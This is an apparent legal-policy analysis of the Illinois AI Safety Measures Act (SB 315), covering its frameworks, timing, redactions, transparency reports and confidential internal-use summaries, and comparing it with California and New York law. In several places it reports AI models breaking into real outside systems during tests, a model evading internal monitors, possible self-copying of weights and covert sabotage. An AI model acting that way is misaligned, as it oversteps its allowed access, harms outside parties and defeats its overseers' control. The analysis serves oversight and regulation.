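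On September 30, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged the engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

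Topic 7 covers only model weights, so a developer's answer to it can leave out the risk that someone records a conversation about how its models are trained. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the methods that improve AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A recording that revealed how to train a frontier model at half the cost might do as much damage as a stolen model. Topic 7 also does not cover a rival that trains its own model on another model's answers, since the rival never obtains that model's weights.

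*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Cathedral, an outside security start-up, used AI agents to get into business software that Anthropic relied on and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages in under 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day it learned of the intrusion. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the systems contained contact details for some customers, but that Cathedral did not reach model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with the models.

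Topic 7 does not cover customer records, salaries or office messages. It would become relevant if someone could reach the weights through the business software, for instance if an employee had posted a password for the model servers on Slack. A thorough answer to topic 7 would explain how the developer keeps its suppliers' software away from those servers. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report and told reporters that outside software is hard for everyone to manage but that Anthropic could have done better.

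Topic 7 also does not cover a model that attacks someone else's systems. The Act addresses a model's use in cyberattacks through its definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment connected the models to the internet. Anthropic called this partly a failure of operational security, but the weights were not the target. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be a harder case. It is unclear whether a model counts as an "internal party", although topic 10, on models that get around oversight, would probably cover this case.

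A developer must tell the state about a theft of model weights only if the theft injures someone or fits another item on the Act's list of critical safety incidents. Crowell & Moring's summary omits the injury condition, which makes the duty look broader than it is.

Suppose a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights in March and the developer finds out in April. The developer would not have to report the theft, though the Attorney General could sue if the developer had ignored the security practices in its framework. In September the group uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that the theft led to the death. It may never have those facts, because the stolen copy is running on somebody else's machines.

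## When and in what form must the framework be published, reviewed and changed?

A large frontier developer must have a framework on its website from January 1, 2028. The Act's duties with no start date of their own presumably begin on its effective date, which LegiScan lists as January 1, 2027.

| Duty | Start | Does the provision give its own date? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | January 1, 2027 | Yes |
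| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, ban on misleading statements | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Transparency report: basic facts about the model | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Transparency report: large developers' risk summaries | Unclear: 2027 or 2028 | No |
| Internal-use summary | Probably January 1, 2027 | No |
| Framework | January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| Independent audit | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if that is later | Yes |
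| The Agency's first annual report | By January 1, 2029 | Yes |

The 90-day grace period applies only to the audit. On a literal reading, a company that becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, because of its 2028 revenue, must publish its framework that same day, even though its 2028 accounts may not yet be final.

### How the framework duty came to start in 2028

The delay was a late addition. Edly-Allen filed the first version of the law, Senate Floor Amendment 1, on May 11, 2026. In that text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the framework duty had no start date of its own, so it would have started with the Act, and audits would have started on January 1, 2027. Eight days later, Edly-Allen filed Amendment 2, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which added the words "Beginning January 1, 2028"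 before the framework duty. It also moved the audits to 2028 and the Agency's first annual report from 2028 to 2029, and added the disclosure statement. The Senate adopted both amendments, and two more, on the day it passed the bill.

Nobody appears to have publicly explained the delay. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reported that the amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the Agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but did not say which of them wanted the later date or why. The audits had drawn criticism in committee, where John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that he saw nothing in the first version to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor.

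A shortage of qualified auditors might explain why the drafters delayed the audits. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit. The shortage is a weaker reason for delaying the frameworks, which the same companies already need in California and will need in New York from January 1, 2027. Perhaps the drafters wanted the audits and the frameworks to start together, but an auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have only a few weeks of compliance to examine.

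The delay changes little for companies that already comply elsewhere, and Latham & Watkins tell them to expect no significant new spending for more than a year. Illinois mainly gives up its own power to enforce frameworks during 2027, and it may keep some of that power. The penalties section covers a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and has no start date, so the Attorney General could argue in 2027 that a company had broken a framework it wrote for California. A court might well reject this argument because it would leave the 2028 date with little effect. The ban on misleading statements about a framework is easier to apply in 2027 because it does not depend on any duty to have one.

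### What a large developer owes in 2027

SB 315 is less clear about what a large developer must publish with a model it releases in 2027. The transparency report has no start date of its own. Every frontier developer must include basic facts that don't depend on a framework, such as the model's intended uses. But a large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its framework and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework's requirements, even though Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028.

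The mismatch began with Amendment 2. In the first version, all of these duties would have started together. The second version delayed the framework but left the wording of the transparency report unchanged. It is unclear whether Edly-Allen intended this result.

The duty to publish risk summaries seems to apply before 2028 to a developer that already has a framework, because a document can fit the Act's definition of a framework before Illinois requires anyone to write one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* probably fits it. If OpenAI released a new frontier model in March 2027, it would have assessments under that framework to summarize. A developer with no framework would publish only the basic facts. One could instead conclude that the summaries also wait until 2028, since a developer cannot assess a model under a document that does not exist. But the first reading seems best because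 it gives effect to every word of both provisions.

The duty to submit internal-use summaries should start in January 2027, because it covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and doesn't mention a framework. On the default schedule of every three months, the first summary would be due around the end of March. It could be delayed because the Agency must first set up a confidential channel for these summaries, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. Also, until the framework duty starts, no provision clearly requires a developer to assess its internal use, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send.

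Law firms differ on the dates. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the framework and audit provisions start in 2028 and most others in 2027, which fits the Act's text best. Morrison Foerster also gives 2028 for those two duties, but gives no date for the transparency report or the internal-use summary. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "many substantive compliance obligations" beginning in 2028, but gives dates only for the same two duties.

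DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes only the audit as delayed, omitting the opening words of Section 10(a). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) likewise gives the 2028 date for audits but no date for the framework.

Two other firms seem to assign the 2028 date to too many duties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the signing, puts "transparency reporting" in 2028. This is probably a loose label, because the paper later attaches that date to the framework, under a heading about a "transparency framework". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the framework and the audit correctly in its opening summary. But a long sentence in the body starts with the 2028 date and goes on to list transparency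 reports, incident reports and the disclosure statement. The disclosure statement clearly starts in 2027, as the firm states in its summary.

None of these firms discusses the link between the risk summaries and the framework, so their accounts do little to settle the point. It may matter little in practice, because California and New York will both require transparency reports throughout 2027. But according to Wilson Sonsini, only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so a developer that reused its California report unchanged could break the Illinois rule a year earlier than it expected.

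### The yearly review

A large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once per year. If it reviews the framework and reasonably decides that it still works, it can leave the text unchanged. LegiScan's synopsis and Crowell & Moring describe a duty to update the framework annually, which is stricter than the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the duty as a review.

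"As appropriate" may not leave the decision to update entirely to the developer, because the framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update. For example, a developer might write that it will revise its hacking threshold whenever a model gets a perfect score on the test used for that threshold. If a model does so and the developer doesn't revise the threshold, the developer has broken its own framework, even if it carried out the yearly review carefully.

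The Act does not specify whether "once per year" means once each calendar year or every twelve months. Under the calendar-year reading, a developer could review its framework in January 2028 and again in December 2029, 23 months later. That is a long time in this field, where OpenAI's models went from GPT-5.6 Sol to a model with the highest level of hacking ability within one summer.

A developer also does not have to announce a review or publish its conclusions. If the framework on its website hasn't changed, the public can't tell whether the developer reviewed it thoroughly or didn't review it at all. Only the auditor would be in a good position to find out.

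### Changing the framework

If the developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material". In other areas of law, the word usually means important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgment. A court would probably apply a similar test here, such as whether the change affects how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

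The length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material. A developer could reorganize a chapter without changing any of its promises, and that would probably not be material. Replacing "will" with "may" in the sentence "we will delay release until an outside laboratory has confirmed our safeguards" changes only one word but removes the promise. Replacing one hacking test with another is harder to classify because it depends on whether the new test is easier to pass. Changes that are not material need no justification, but the developer must still publish the framework it actually follows.

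The 30 days run from the modification, so the public may learn of a change only after the developer has acted on it. For example, a developer could weaken its release rules on March 1, release a model under the new rules on March 10, and still meet the deadline by publishing them on March 31. Whether it complied with its framework on March 10 depends on which version counted as the framework that day. The Act requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, which suggests that the two should be the same document and that the old version binds until the new one is published. Leaving the old rules online while following weaker ones might also be a misleading statement. But the 30-day rule seems to assume that a developer can change its framework first and publish later, so the developer would have a reasonable defense.

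However, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework cannot erase the violation by later deleting the promise.

Anthropic made a far-reaching change in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. These were promises to hold back on its own, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards were not good enough. The Illinois rule did not apply. If it had, and if the policy counted as Anthropic's framework, the change would almost certainly have been material, because a promise to stop is about the strongest a developer can make. (If a company keeps such a promise in a separate voluntary policy, the same doubt arises as with OpenAI's two documents.)

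Anthropic would then have had 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The Act sets no standard for how good a justification must be, so a weak but honest one would be enough for a company to drop the commitment. The company could write that a pause by one developer achieves little while less careful ones carry on. Critics could answer that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, because that is when the company will most want to continue. No Illinois official would have to decide who was right. The Attorney General could sue if the justification was materially false or misleading, for example if a company cited new safety research when its real reason was a launch date.

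Even so, the duty to explain has some value, because it gives critics a stated reason to dispute and creates a record of when the change was made. A company that has once justified weakening its framework by pointing to its competitors will find it awkward to give a different account later.

### What the developer may black out

Section 10(g) allows a developer to redact the published framework only where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. The same rule applies to the other documents that a developer publishes under Section 10, including transparency reports and audit reports.

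The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows. Blacking out text without explanation would not normally be enough. For example, the developer might note in its framework that it removed two paragraphs on its monitoring software because they would help an intruder avoid detection.

DLA Piper describes redaction as a matter for the developer's discretion. A court could enforce the limit set by the word "necessary", but somebody would first have to suspect that a redaction went too far, and few people will see the redacted text. Auditors will see it, because the Act gives them the unredacted versions of published materials. The state may not, because, as DLA Piper points out, no provision gives the Agency or any other state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports.

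Amendment 1 would have let the Agency and the Attorney General request an audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendment 2, whose version became law, instead gave them access subject to all the ordinary redactions. Yet the General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the Agency or the Attorney General from public records requests, so it must have expected the state to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit.

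The developer must comply with the whole framework, including any parts it redacts. It must also keep the redacted information for five years so that it can be checked later. The Act does not specify when the five years start. If they run from publication, a developer that redacts part of its framework in January 2028 could destroy the redacted text in January 2033, even if the same framework were still in force. The rule for audit reports is safer because the developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

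## What must developers disclose about their risk assessments, and to whom?

A large frontier developer must give two accounts of the catastrophic risks it finds. It publishes one in the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model it releases. It sends the other to the Agency in confidence, by default every three months, covering the risks of its internal use of its models. The public account is not due until customers can use the model, so the state depends on the confidential one before then.

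### The public summaries

Every frontier developer's transparency report contains seven basic facts, including the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Section 10(c) requires a large developer to add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it conducted under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
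- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra too early for this rule to apply, but its published account shows what could go under most of these headings. The hacking tests would count as assessments, and OpenAI's conclusion that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability would be one of the results. The refusal training and monitors would go under the other steps.

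The Act sets no length or level of detail for a summary, so a far shorter text might also comply. A developer could write that it tested the model for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks and judged the remaining risk acceptable, that one outside firm took part, and that its safety committee approved the release. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

California legislators at first wanted to require more disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, describes a draft that would have required developers to publish how much access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and any limits their contracts put on speaking to the public or to officials. If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would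 also have had to publish its reasons for releasing it and the weaknesses of the assessments behind the decision.

The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that those requirements had been removed by September, and the Illinois list follows the September version item by item. A reader of an Illinois transparency report may therefore learn that an outside laboratory tested a model, but not how much time the laboratory had or whether it was free to publish a bad result.

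Illinois legislators added one requirement of their own, that the summaries be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but they did not define "machine-readable". The term usually means that software can pick out individual facts, for example from a file with labeled fields for each test, its score and the threshold the developer compared it with. A researcher could then collect every developer's scores with a short program instead of reading hundreds of pages. This would work much better if all developers used the same layout, but no provision requires them to. Machine-readable files can also contain false scores, so the format alone does not verify a developer's claims.

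Developers already publish long technical documents, known as system cards or model cards, when they release a model. Section 10(c)(4) lets them use these documents to comply with paragraphs (1) and (2), which cover the basic facts and the four summaries. It does not mention paragraph (3), which contains the machine-readable rule. A system card laid out only for human readers could therefore have the right content and still break the rule on format. Publishing a small data file with the card would be an easy fix.

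### Why internal use has its own duty

A developer does not have to produce a transparency report while it uses a model only internally, even if it does so for months or never releases the model. California's law covers internal use because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, a model can create risks even when only a company's employees use it.

The model that employees use may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the two can differ in how the company configures them, who has access to them and what those people do with them. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. OpenAI's figure of 91.5 percent for the jailbreaks that Astra refused would not apply to such a version. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also counts staff use of a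 released model as internal use if they run it with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters. An accurate transparency report about the public product can therefore be a poor guide to the models running inside the company.

Much of what now runs there does AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months. A model that helps build its successor works close to the training code and perhaps the monitoring software, and a flaw it introduces there could carry over into later models.

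Developers and regulators already treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that frontier AI companies have set thresholds for this ability in their safety policies, and that the European Union's code of practice lists it among its sources of systemic risk. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. A developer that found its model had doubled the speed of its AI research would have no catastrophic risk to report on that ground alone. It would need to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model would, for example, evade the company's control and cause harm on the required scale.

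Incidents in the summer of 2026 also showed that a company's internal work with a model can affect outsiders. One was the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. By September 9, Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment of those cases concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

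The Act's 72-hour reporting rule would cover an intrusion like these only if it met the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires an injury or a catastrophe. The internal-use summary does not depend on either, so it could reveal the underlying weakness to the state, provided the developer had assessed whether a worse version of the same event could be catastrophic.

The Act does not define internal use, but the ordinary meaning of the phrase seems wide enough to include a developer testing its own model. The list of critical safety incidents supports this reading. It excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it, whereas legislators made no exception for tests when they referred to internal use.

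A larger gap is that the duty applies only to *large* frontier developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model, use it in research for two years and never release it. It would not have to publish a transparency report or send the Agency an internal-use summary. It might never have to tell the state anything about the model unless a critical safety incident occurred.

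### What the Agency receives, and when

Section 10(e) requires a large frontier developer to send the Agency "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" it chooses. The developer must notify the Agency and the Attorney General of that schedule in writing, and send updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency".

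The reference to the Agency's agreement, which California's version lacks, is ambiguous. Morrison Foerster and Latham & Watkins both take it to mean that the Agency must agree to the schedule, but the grammar also allows the reading that only updates need its agreement. The firms' reading makes more sense, because legislators had little reason to give the Agency a say over updates to a schedule but not over the schedule itself.

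The difference would matter if a developer proposed to report once a year. The Agency could refuse under the firms' reading, but under the narrower one the Attorney General might have to persuade a court that a yearly schedule is unreasonable.

A developer could also improve the schedule by offering to send the Agency a summary before each new model goes into wide use among its staff, and another whenever it gives the model new powers. The Agency would then learn about a risk before the developer took it, rather than up to three months later.

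The Act does not specify what a summary must contain. A summary need not name the model, give the number of employees who use it or include any test results, and the machine-readable rule does not apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* similarly criticizes SB 53 for giving California summaries without the evaluation data behind them, and for not defining which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. The Illinois Act does not define these changes either. If a developer removes a model's safety filters for its researchers in the first week of a quarter, no provision clearly requires it to tell the Agency before the quarter ends.

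*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes the internal-use reports required in California, New York and the European Union as covering a developer's safeguards and any remaining risks. That standard is sensible, but it goes beyond what the text of Section 10(e) requires.

For example, a useful summary based on OpenAI's published material on Astra would identify the danger (a model that sabotages the company's work unnoticed), the evidence for it (Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors in tests) and the safeguards against it (stricter isolation and an alignment test that can block internal use).

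The Agency would still need to know how often the model got past the monitors, since "sometimes" could mean one attempt in five or one in five thousand. It would also need to know whether another check would have caught what the monitors missed, and why the company thought the remaining risk was worth taking.

A developer could instead send one sentence saying that it had assessed its internal use during the quarter and found the risk acceptable. The penalties section covers a failure to transmit a "compliant document", so the Attorney General could argue that such a sentence is not a summary and therefore does not comply. Because the Act sets no standard for the summary, that argument would be weaker against a document that gave even a little information about the assessment.

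Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the same duty in SB 53 makes companies file every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that the reports could become a formality unless the state analyzes them and shares what it learns. Whether anyone analyzes the summaries matters much more than the requirement to file when nothing has changed, since a developer with nothing new to report can write a short summary and may not have to write one at all.

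### Does "any assessment" require an assessment?

Several accounts of SB 315 and SB 53 imply that developers must assess catastrophic risks, not just summarize any assessments they choose to make. Without that requirement, a developer could avoid the duty to summarize by making no assessments. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, SB 315 requires large developers "to assess catastrophic risks". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes SB 53 as requiring them to assess and manage the risk from internal use. The Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53 as requiring a company to periodically send "an assessment of any catastrophic risks" that its internal use creates.

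The Carnegie Endowment's phrase has almost the same words as the statute, but the different order changes the developer's duty. A developer that must send an assessment of any risks has to make one, whereas a developer that must send a summary of any assessment only has to report on those it has made.

Read alone, Section 10(e) therefore requires developers to report their risk assessments but does not require them to conduct any. The history of the California text supports this reading. Both of the Assembly committee's analyses explained that the bill required developers to say "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which allows for the possibility that they do not. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) likewise describes the public duty as covering the assessments that developers "conduct".

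The framework changes this starting in 2028. Topic 10 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use. This is not a direct requirement to assess, but it has some of the same effect because the developer must comply with whatever approach it describes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* leaves out the words about describing an approach, which makes the topic look like a direct requirement.

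Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for attempts to evade oversight before more than 100 employees use it. If the company gives a model to 500 employees without testing it, it violates its framework but not Section 10(e), because there is no assessment to summarize. If it runs the test but does not report the result, it keeps that promise but violates Section 10(e). Together, the two provisions would require both the test and the report.

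How much the Agency learns therefore depends on how much assessment the developer commits to in its framework. A developer could commit to assessing internal use only "where appropriate", or only once a model passes a high threshold, but it could hardly omit assessments entirely and still have a framework. In 2027, before Illinois requires a framework, the Agency will depend on assessments that developers make voluntarily or under other laws.

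The word "any" most naturally means every assessment, so a company that assessed the same model four times could not report only the most reassuring result. The Act does not specify how formal an assessment must be. A 60-page report by the safety team clearly counts, and a worried engineer's two-page memo might too, though the company would have an obvious motive to decide that the memo did not.

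A developer must report even if its assessment finds no material risk. The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only foreseeable and material risks, so it could be read to exempt such an assessment. But Section 15(b), which sets up the channel for these summaries, refers to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk. That wording includes an assessment that looked for such a risk and found none.

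The main danger is that the rule discourages developers from looking for risks in their internal use of models. A company that examines this use closely will have more to report, and its reports will contain more bad news. Confidentiality weakens this disincentive, which is one of the better arguments for it. A company also has its own reasons to find out whether a model is sabotaging its code. Still, a developer that wanted to report less could run fewer assessments or describe them as routine quality checks.

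The Act does not require a developer to tell the Agency that it made no assessments in a given quarter. If no summary arrives, the Agency cannot tell whether the developer had nothing to summarize or failed to file. The Agency could reduce this problem when it designs its submission form by including a box for "no assessment this quarter" and asking why. Few developers would want to be seen refusing to fill in the box, even if they questioned whether they had to.

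### Who may read the internal-use summaries

The Agency must consult the Attorney General and set up a mechanism for developers to submit the summaries confidentially. As of early December 2026, less than a month before the Act takes effect, the Agency does not appear to have published one. In California, the emergency services office (Cal OES) already has a page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a secure portal for submitting both internal-use summaries and reports of critical safety incidents.

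The Agency and the Attorney General must limit access to the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know the information" and protect them from everyone else. Section 10(e) directs developers to send summaries only to the Agency, but the access rule covers both offices, so legislators evidently expected some of the Attorney General's staff to see them. The Act also exempts the summaries from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them through public records requests. The exemption has no end date, so a summary could remain secret long after the model it describes has become obsolete.

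The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions for trade secrets and security, on a schedule that their safety protocols specified in days. By September the legislature had replaced publication with confidential summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change and the removal of mandatory audits among those made to address opponents' concerns. Illinois SB 315 requires audits, but it also keeps the summaries confidential.

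There is a reasonable case for keeping internal-use assessments confidential. An honest assessment might explain exactly how a model got around the company's monitors, which would be useful to anyone trying to do the same. It might also reveal to competitors what an unreleased model can do. And a company will probably write more vaguely if it expects its assessment to be made public.

But the July draft already allowed redactions, so California could have protected sensitive details without keeping the whole document secret. Secrecy also prevents public criticism, which is the main check on the rest of the disclosure scheme. Outsiders can criticize a weak published framework, but only a few officials can read and object to a weak internal-use summary sent to the Agency.

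Those officials have no express duty to read the internal-use summaries. Section 15(d) requires the Agency and the Attorney General to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and Section 15(e) lets them share those reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Neither provision mentions the summaries. If a summary described a danger that a federal agency could handle better, the Agency would have to decide whether the federal staff had a "need to know", and it would have no clear authority to send them the summary.

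The Act also gives the Agency no express power to act on what it reads. If a summary reported that a model evaded monitoring in a third of tests and that the company intended to keep using it to write training code, the Agency could not demand the full assessment, order more tests or tell the company to stop. It could question the contact whom the developer must name in its disclosure statement as responsible for "receiving inquiries relating to this Act", but the Act does not expressly require anyone to answer.

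It could draw the Attorney General's attention to the summary. If the company had promised in its framework that no model would write training code until it had passed a monitoring test, the summary would be good evidence of a violation. Without such a promise, the company might not have broken any rule.

The public could learn something about these assessments from the Agency's annual report. Besides incident data, the report must include information that the Agency "deems relevant to frontier model safety" and any changes to the Act that it recommends. The Agency could write, for example, that several developers had found their models evading oversight, without naming them. It would have to be careful, because with perhaps five to eight companies filing, readers might easily guess which ones it meant. The Act also forbids including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity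 or public safety.

Some of the same information may have to become public when a developer releases the model. The transparency report must summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" that the developer conducted under its framework. The framework must cover internal use, so the summary seems to have to include any assessment of how employees use that model. The exemption from public records requests does not help the developer here, because it protects the report the state holds and not the underlying assessment.

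The text does not exempt internal-use assessments from publication, though a developer could fairly argue that legislators would not have created a confidential channel for them if they meant developers to publish the same material a few months later. A cautious developer would publish at least a brief summary and redact what is truly sensitive. If the developer never releases the model, the question of publication does not arise, and the public may never see any of the assessment.

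### One model, from first use to release

The table follows a hypothetical large frontier developer through 2028, the first year in which all the duties apply. The developer's employees start using a new model in February, and the developer releases it in September. The developer keeps to the default schedule and files at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the public gets | What the Agency gets |
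|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | The framework duty begins | The framework | A renewed disclosure statement and a fee |
| February 1 | The developer tests the model for hacking ability and evasion of oversight, then gives it to its engineers | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| March 31 | The first quarter ends | Nothing | A summary of the February assessment |
| May 10 | The developer assesses the risk of letting the model run experiments unattended, then allows it | Nothing | Nothing yet |
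| June 30 | The second quarter ends | Nothing | A summary of the May assessment |
| July 20 | During a test, the model breaks into another company's server; nobody is hurt and the model does not deceive its developer | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| August | An outside laboratory evaluates the model | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| September 12 | The developer releases the model | The transparency report, with its risk summaries | Nothing separate |
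| September 30 | The third quarter ends | Nothing new | A summary of any assessment made since June |
| December 31 | The fourth quarter ends; researchers have been using a version that refuses nothing | Nothing new | A summary of any assessment of that version |

The Agency first hears about the model two months after the engineers start using it, and the public hears more than seven months after. The Agency's head start depends on when the engineers start using the model. If they had started on July 5, the first summary would have been due on September 30, and officials could have learned about the model when the public did, from the transparency report on September 12.

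The disclosure duties are weakest for the July break-in, which is not a critical safety incident and so does not trigger the 72-hour rule. If the developer investigates whether the same behavior could cause a catastrophe, it must summarize that assessment by the end of September. If it treats the break-in as a configuration error and only fixes the test environment, it may have nothing to send. Whether it has to investigate depends on its framework. A promise to reassess a model after any unauthorized access to an outside system would require an investigation, but a general promise to "learn from incidents" probably would not.

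The August evaluation does not require a transparency report, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation is not deployment. The September report must disclose the laboratory's involvement, but it needs to include the laboratory's findings only to the extent that they form part of the developer's assessments and results.

The confidential reports continue after the September release because the developer's staff still use the model. By December, the version staff use differs from the public one, and the September transparency report does not describe it. The developer does not owe a new transparency report for that version because it never offers it to customers.

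Each year, an independent auditor checks the developer's compliance with Section 10, including the duty to send these summaries. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so it could compare each summary with the full assessment, which the Agency cannot do. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

If the developer had decided in September to keep the model for its own use, the public would have received only the framework and the audit report that year, and neither would have had to mention the model.

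## How do the Illinois duties compare with California's SB 53?

A company that complies with California's SB 53 already does most of what Illinois will require. The ten framework topics, the definition of catastrophic risk and the rules on reviewing, changing and redacting documents are the same in substance and mostly word for word. Illinois adds a yearly audit, a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and some smaller requirements, several of them copied from New York.

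### How California's wording reached Illinois

The wording grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that went well beyond disclosure and that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, the bill would have required developers to put safety protections in place before training began, undergo a yearly independent audit, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

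In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. His request led to the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credit the group with "sound principles". SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's new bill, dropped the shutdown and pre-training rules, the audit and the 72-hour deadline, and capped fines at $1 million per violation. Newsom signed the bill, which was mainly a disclosure law.

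New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

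Hochul signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the Illinois Act. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one taken mostly from California law. It drops the ban on risky releases and the audit requirement but keeps the 72-hour deadline.

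SB 3312, which Edly-Allen filed on February 3, was one of several models available to Illinois legislators in 2026. Judging by the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), the bill followed SB 53 closely, even including a public computing cluster, ILCompute, to match California's planned CalCompute.

A stricter bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was before the Senate as SB 3261. It used much of SB 53's wording but closed several of its gaps:

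- A developer's safety plan had to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if the developer carried it out.
- A developer could not use or release a model that posed such a risk.
- Theft of a frontier model's weights counted as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- The plan had to cover the use of models for AI research, where this could materially increase catastrophic risk.
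- A yearly auditor had to point out any part of the plan too unclear to check.

It also required chatbot companies to protect children. But like California's law, it set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and capped fines for AI developers at $1 million per violation.

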